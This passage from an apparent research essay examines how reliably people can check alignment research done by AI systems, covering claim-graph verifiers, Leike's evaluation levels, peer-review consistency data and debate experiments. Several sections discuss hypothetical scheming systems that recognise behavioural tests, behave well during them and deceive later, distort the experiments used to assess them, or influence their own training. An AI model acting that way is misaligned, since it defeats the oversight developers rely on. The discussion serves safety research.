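The errors in the steps may not be independent either, in which case even the 36% is wrong. If they all occur together, because every step depends on the same doubtful definition, the chance that every step is right is 98%. If no two ever occur together, as in the earlier example of five premises, exactly one step is always wrong and the argument never works. So if all we know is that each step has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that the whole argument is right could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

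Nor does a figure of 98% measured on ordinary arguments necessarily apply to those of an AI system that has learned what reviewers accept.

### Graphs of claims

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, turned this approach into software that checks the work of AI agents. The software produces what they call a certificate, in these stages:

1. A language model reads the agent's work and writes it out as a claim graph, in which arrows show which claims depend on which.
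2. Another model turns each claim into required checks. For the final claim, it sees only the original task and the starting conditions, so the agent can't make its own goal easier.
3. A critic looks for a situation in which every check would pass although the claim is false, or one in which the claim is true but a check would fail.
4. Other models choose a method for each check, run it and review the evidence.
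5. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict. A crash or a missing result never counts as a pass.

An intermediate claim can't get a better verdict than any claim it depends on. The final claim is an exception because it has its own list of checks. An agent can reach a right answer by a wrong argument, so a broken step doesn't necessarily mean the final claim is wrong.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on recorded attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For 36 tasks, the five attempts included both successes and failures. The system ranked a successful attempt first, or tied for first, on 30 of those tasks, compared with 24 for a method that used the same language model to give scores. When an agent received the system's objections while working, it solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, but took roughly ten times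 as long.

In one case, an agent had written fast code for a calculation on small tables of numbers, and the code got full marks on a benchmark. The system then tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the code gave a wrong answer. That input is a certificate in the strict sense, because anyone can run the code on it and see the failure.

The positive verdicts are weaker. Of the six misses, there were two where the system approved failed work (a soundness failure), two where it rejected the only successful attempt (a completeness failure), and two where it couldn't run the decisive checks.

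In a separate example, the system wrongly approved an answer. The task was to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query, but the agent had ranked the documents incorrectly. The system compared the agent's answer with the agent's own ranking, found that they agreed, and approved the answer with a score of 0.9998. A stronger language model avoided this mistake, but both models approved a repaired database after checking it against the agent's own repair. Sun and colleagues say this is "not an end-to-end proof system", since language models still interpret the task and judge the evidence.

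The critic could easily attack the claim that the next system isn't scheming. Given any list of behavioural tests, the critic could describe a system that recognises every test, behaves well during it and schemes later. Under the rules of Sun and colleagues, a claim remains unverified if such an attack still stands after the last round. That would be a fair verdict, but the developer would still have to decide whether to deploy.

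### Leike's levels

Another approach is to let critics attack the whole piece of work and trust it if it survives. In his 2023 talk, Leike sorted tasks by how much help people need to evaluate them. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks without help. For level two they need an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and for level three they need a level-two assistant.

He then applied the levels to alignment research. Work at level two has no flaw that a person would confirm once somebody pointed it out. With y for a suspected flaw and H = 1 when a person confirms it, the condition is:

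**∀y H(work, y) = 0**

Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a flaw that such work must not have. An AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the system under study that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't make this mistake, and a reviewer might not look for it, but anyone who sees the file name can understand the problem.

At level three, an objection can itself be too hard for an unaided person to judge. A critic might submit a 60-page analysis of a system's internal workings as evidence of a hidden goal. The reviewer then needs an assistant to look for flaws in the analysis. Leike describes level-three research as work that can't be refuted by research free of flaws that people can evaluate. Every objection y must therefore contain a flaw z that a person would confirm:

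**∀y ∃z H(work, y, z) = 1**

As a member of Leike's audience remarked, this resembles the classes above NP and coNP. Leike agreed that research at level two would already get people very far. He also accepted that some problems may lie outside all the levels, but hoped that a technique found within the levels could align AI systems on tasks beyond them.

Leike said the main difficulty is knowing which level a task belongs to. An AI system may be better at this than its supervisors. If it recognises a level-four task while they are using level-three methods, their methods won't constrain what it does. Leike didn't know how to solve this.

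### Why a good record can be withdrawn

Both formulas begin with "for every y", but reviewers have only a record that critics looked for a flaw and did not find one.

When a checker tests a certificate, its answer V(x, w) depends only on the claim x and the evidence w, not on who has looked at the certificate or when. For example, the factors 83 and 97 will always show that 8051 is composite. A record of surviving criticism depends on which critics took part, what they knew and when they stopped. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. The theorem turned out to be true, but Kempe's proof didn't establish it.

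Surviving criticism is still evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose half of all safety arguments have a serious flaw, and critics eventually find 90% of these flaws but can't recognise the other 10%. An argument that survives a very thorough review then has about a 9% chance of being flawed, down from 50%. Only critics without the same blind spots could reduce this further.

A mathematician can withdraw a flawed proof without much harm, but a developer that deploys Agent 1 because of a good record may learn about the flaw too late to withdraw the agent. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, Agent 1 will also have helped produce the evidence about Agent 2, so that evidence would need another review.

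### Ten papers with one assumption

An overall safety assessment would normally combine all these kinds of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways it could be convincing but wrong. One is that individual papers could contain errors that reviewers miss. AI systems may make unfamiliar mistakes, as with the file name, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. They may also produce so many papers that reviewers have to hurry.

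The other way doesn't need any paper to be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that Agent N + 1 isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Some numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that:

- Before reading the papers, assessors give the system a 20% chance of scheming.
- A system that isn't scheming always produces a favourable result.
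- A scheming system produces a favourable result half the time, independently in each paper, if the shared theory is right.
- If the theory is wrong, a scheming system always produces a favourable result.

After ten favourable results, with L for the chance that a scheming system would produce all ten, the probability of scheming is:

**0.2 × L / (0.2 × L + 0.8)**

If the assessors are certain of the theory, L is 1/1,024, and the chance that the system is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, L is about 0.1, and the chance of scheming is about 1 in 41, where it would stay even after a hundred more papers based on the same theory.

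Assessors can allow for the shared theory if they know about it, but they may not. Connections between papers can also be impossible to detect by comparing the papers two at a time. For example, consider three claims about two fair coin tosses: the first lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two match. Knowing whether one claim is true doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing about any two settles the third. The connections can also change over time. If Agent N + 1 learned to influence its own training, all the papers that relied on the assumption that it couldn't would fail together.

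Bowkis and colleagues consider asking an AI system to pick out a few key papers. This would make the evidence easier to combine, but the assessors would have to trust the system's choice. They also suggest having agents periodically write a few new papers that summarize what a large body of research has learned. A separate agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from these summaries, which would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. This would give reviewers something short to check, but a summary could get a perfect score by repeating a mistake that runs through all the original papers.

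Human research has the same problems. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity eventually led them to abandon the idea. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas and survive being wrong. An overly optimistic safety assessment, however, might lead a developer to release a misaligned AI system before anyone caught the error.

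The argument gives good reasons to distrust a large body of favourable papers, but it gives no estimate of how often an assessment would fail in this way, so it is hard to say how much extra evidence a developer should demand.

### Can human feedback correct shared errors?

A reader made a similar argument in the comments on *Alignment is not solved*. The reader wrote that human science is trustworthy because independent groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. If one AI model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the whole field could make the same mistake with nobody able to notice.

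Leike agreed this was worth worrying about. He expected a period in which AI systems do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results, so people could notice the shared errors and change the systems' instructions to avoid them. He thought most of the small judgements in research don't matter much, though he called poor performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points.

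The reader also worried that human examples would give less guidance as AI systems surpassed humans. Leike replied that a human-level automated researcher doesn't need to go much beyond human ability, so developers can collect examples from working alignment researchers. The automated researcher would then handle further scaling.

The reader answered that the systems' judgement might become too good in ways nobody can follow. Experienced scientists often have a sense of which projects will be useful but struggle to explain it. An AI system that produces many papers' worth of work a week could develop such a sense very quickly. People would then have to let it choose the direction of research without understanding why, or overrule it and lose much of the benefit.

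Human feedback seems likely to correct mistakes that only AI systems make, once people notice them. It does much less to correct mistakes that the systems share with people, since they learned from human writing and approval. If people mistakenly believe that a test measures honesty, and the systems have learned the same mistake, nobody will write an instruction to correct it.

### Carlsmith's case for cautious optimism

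Carlsmith takes evaluation problems seriously but thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He divides research by how people evaluate it:

| Research | How people evaluate it | Human track record |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | A measured quantity improves | Easiest to evaluate |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes mathematics | Fairly strong |
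| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Fairly weak |

His examples of conceptual research include philosophy and forecasts about the distant future. He believes people have made progress in such fields, but they also disagree persistently, so he doesn't want to rely on their judgement alone.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first. A lot of this research could improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on ways to help people judge difficult arguments, and develop better tools for examining what happens inside an AI system. People could later use these methods to automate conceptual research.

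He aims for an AI system that safely does alignment research at the level of top human experts, which is easier than building a safe superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic that this won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He points out that the people who built rockets and nuclear reactors learned most of what they needed from experiments and mathematics.

Rocket engineers could also learn from rockets that exploded. In alignment, that kind of feedback might come from a disaster. Carlsmith accepts that any adequate safety case must be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He doubts that this requires so much new conceptual work that people would need AI to do it.

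Bowkis and colleagues have doubts about that task even when people do it. Carlsmith's plan could greatly improve the evidence without making the last step reliable, but good experiments could reduce the number of doubtful judgements that step depends on. For example, if a reliable method for reading a system's goals replaced forty behavioural tests, assessors would have fewer hidden connections to worry about, though they would be relying heavily on that one method.

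Carlsmith also distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which judges research by its content, from process-focused evaluation, which looks at who produced it and how. A reader could use either to decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate. A certificate makes process-focused evaluation unnecessary. For example, the factors of 8051 are equally good evidence whoever supplies them. But for a conceptual argument, knowing that its author was honestly trying to find the truth is valuable evidence.

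When the author is an AI system, that evidence depends on knowing whether the system is scheming. Carlsmith thinks current models are quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first models able to do expert-level research may not be either. But a scheming system could distort the experiments people use to judge whether to trust it. If people had to use such a system, he would be more optimistic about getting safe experimental work from it than safe conceptual work, because experiments are easier to check without trusting whoever ran them.

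## What tests of human and model checkers show

Peer reviewers judge research that comes without a certificate. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike uses their record as evidence that checking research is easier than producing it. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and that four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet two committees that judge the same papers agree on 77% of them, which he calls "an incredibly high agreement rate".

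### Two committees for the same papers

The 77% comes from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, which repeated a smaller one from 2014. Both times, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes the 2021 one.

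| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 | 203 |
| Agreement | 74% | 77% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 61% | 65% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Chance agreement is high because both committees reject most papers. In 2021 one committee accepted 206 papers (23%) and the other 195 (22%). If they had chosen that many at random, both would have accepted the same 5% or so of the papers and rejected the same 60% or so, for 65% agreement. The real committees' agreement was about a third of the way from 65% to 100%.

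Reviewers do detect something, as Leike says, but the 77% figure overstates how much. Anyone who delegates research relies mainly on the acceptances, and the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first one accepted.

Leike's second figure, 94% agreement on which papers deserved an oral or spotlight presentation, is weaker evidence. The disagreement was 5.8%, only 8% lower than the rate expected by chance. Few papers get such a presentation, so committees choosing at random would also agree about 94% of the time, mostly that a paper shouldn't get one.

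Disagreement seems similar at more recent conferences. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public review scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Huang is an independent researcher and the work is exploratory. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang compared it with the 2021 experiment.

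### Agreement and correctness

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the committees had chosen the right papers. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references. Nobody has a list of the papers that deserved acceptance, so neither experiment could measure accuracy.

As a substitute, they looked at citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, accepted papers mostly have high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Citations also measure a paper's influence, not whether it is correct.

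Some of the disagreement may also be about taste. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in scores reflects opinions that other reviewers don't share. Reviewers judge novelty as well as rigour, and they might agree more often if asked only whether a result was true. But two committees could agree on a paper because both missed the same mistake, and the experiments can't show how often that happened.

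### Questions with an answer key

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open language models on nine sets of questions with known answers, so they could measure accuracy. One model answered each question, and then the same model or another judged whether the answer was right.

One measure of a checker's usefulness is its verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right, or 82%, so the gain is 22 percentage points. A checker that accepted all 100 answers would have a gain of zero, even though 60% of its verdicts would be correct.

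Gains were higher for Sudoku, satisfiability with three parts per clause (3SAT), and two sets of school mathematics problems. They were lower for questions about general knowledge, social science and natural science. Lu and colleagues explain that, unlike checking a Sudoku grid, checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as supplying it. For example, a checker who reads that Sydney is the capital of Australia needs to know that the capital is Canberra.

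There is a shortcut for checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), although they say there is none. To test whether A times B equals C, a computer can multiply both sides by a random column of numbers and compare the results. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, this takes about 30,000 multiplications instead of a million, and repeating the test makes an undetected error very unlikely. A language model that doesn't use this method has to redo the whole calculation. How easy a task is to check can therefore depend on whether the checker uses a good test.

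Models benefited least from checking their own answers. The more one model's solutions resembled another's, the more likely it was to accept the other's mistakes. This supports the worry that closely related models would miss each other's errors in research.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Checking can be easier than producing, even for facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on ten rewordings of each. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could give it. In most cases, more training closed the gap.

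This fits the results of Lu and colleagues if a little knowledge is enough to recognise an answer but not to recall it. The same pattern appeared with real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they asked it whether a given score was correct, it accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average accuracy of 84%.

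Comparing the model's 84% for checking with its 50% for producing exaggerates the gap, because a guesser would get half the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores. On a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100, the model gets about 68 for checking and 50 for producing, which narrows the gap from 34 points to about 18.

The same study found a case in which the models were worse at checking than answering. After learning a fact, they trained on a new version with a different answer. They then gave only the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them. Their training never included a statement that the old answer was wrong.

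A second model may help less as a checker than its accuracy suggests. On stock-market data, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate, but they got the same questions wrong more than twice as often as they would by chance.

### Mathematical arguments, step by step

Checking a mathematical proof resembles reviewing research more than checking a basketball score does, because the reviewer has to follow an argument. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three AI models write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. After removing badly formatted solutions, they had 200, with 1,860 steps in total. Human experts with access to the official solutions graded every step, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. The experts marked 58% of the steps as right.

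The grading took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, including several rounds of review. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, took up to 15 minutes to write a solution. People therefore took much longer to check a solution carefully than this model took to write one, even though they had the official solutions.

Pandit and colleagues then had each model check its own solutions. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the model got right with the share where its verdict matched the human grade. The second share was higher for all but a few problems, which they take as grounds for some optimism about checking.

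A model can match its solving score by approving every step. If human graders judge six of the ten steps in its solution to be right, a checker that approves all ten agrees with them on six. Its checking score is higher than its solving score if it correctly rejects more steps than it wrongly rejects. A checking score above the solving score is therefore weak evidence that the model would be a useful reviewer.

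The weaker checkers approved most steps, including wrong ones. Judging from its average scores on the whole benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models, approved more than 97% of the right steps but caught only about 44% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 was the best checker, averaging 87% across right and wrong steps. Its average fell to 71% when it had to name the first mistake in a solution or say that there was none. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

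Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, made almost no difference. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its score from 60 to 71 out of 100.

Many of the missed errors were gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value. The human graders noticed this, but another AI model approved the step. Such gaps are also common in conceptual arguments, which have no official solution for a grader to consult.

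### Judges who hear both sides

Debate is meant to expose such gaps. To test whether it does, researchers ask people or weaker AI models to judge questions with known answers. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge decides whether to accept that answer.

In the first experiments, from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing such an adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in the experiments with human advisers arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another early result, in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and so became less accurate.

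Two more recent studies recorded what human judges believed beforehand, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) made the same comparison for both human and AI judges. The results for human judges were:

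| Study | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, unlike advice from a single adviser. In the COVID-19 study, a single adviser did the most harm to people who began with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Among people who began with such beliefs and saw a debate instead, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1%.

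The 16-point gain in the 2026 study calls for more caution because the debate judges started ten points below the others. They had more room to improve, and some of the rise may be regression to the mean. The study also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its statistical test gives no evidence that this rise was more than chance (p = 1.0).

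The single adviser is also a weak baseline for debate. If the adviser is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes the adviser will be right half the time. A more informative comparison would show judges one argument for each answer, without any exchange between the two sides. One of the 2024 experiments included this comparison, and *Confirmation bias* reports that it was the strongest alternative to debate that the experiment tried.

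The evidence is more mixed when the judge is an AI model. The weaker AI judges in the 2026 study didn't improve after debates, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps a weaker model grade a stronger one in fields where people can verify the answers. It also describes a 2025 comparison of four games in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

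Researchers in these experiments knew the right answers, so they could tell whether a judge had moved towards or away from the truth. If two AI systems debated whether leaving out a relevant fact is dishonest, researchers could count how many judges changed their minds, but not how many were right to change them.

### Research without an answer key

A few tests involve actual research questions. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both resulting studies. These studies had no benchmark to settle whether they had succeeded, unlike the repairs that Chen and colleagues' agents made to small models.

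The original authors were probably the best judges available, but they had already worked on the same questions and so had done much of the work that delegation is supposed to save. A reviewer who hadn't done that work might have accepted the studies. Two cases are also too few to show how often such authors would reject a good study that disagreed with their own.

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI tools for every stage of research and finds that they can often produce plausible work faster than they can show it is correct. Examples include code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm, and automated reviews that read well but are too lenient.

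One system in the survey wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. At Leike's estimate of 12 hours per paper, people would need 1,200 hours to review them, more than five times as long. Leike compared the time to review a paper with the time a person would need to write it, and reviewing would still be much faster. But that doesn't help reviewers keep up when machines write the papers. The committees also disagree about roughly a quarter of the papers after reviews of this length.

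For a claim such as "the next system is not scheming", researchers can measure how often reviewers agree and how confident they are, but they can't measure accuracy without knowing which systems scheme. They could train some systems to scheme and others not to, then test whether reviewers can tell them apart without being told which is which. This would measure the reviewers' error rate on those systems, but the result might not apply to a system that had learned to scheme without anyone intending it, because its scheming could be much harder to recognise.
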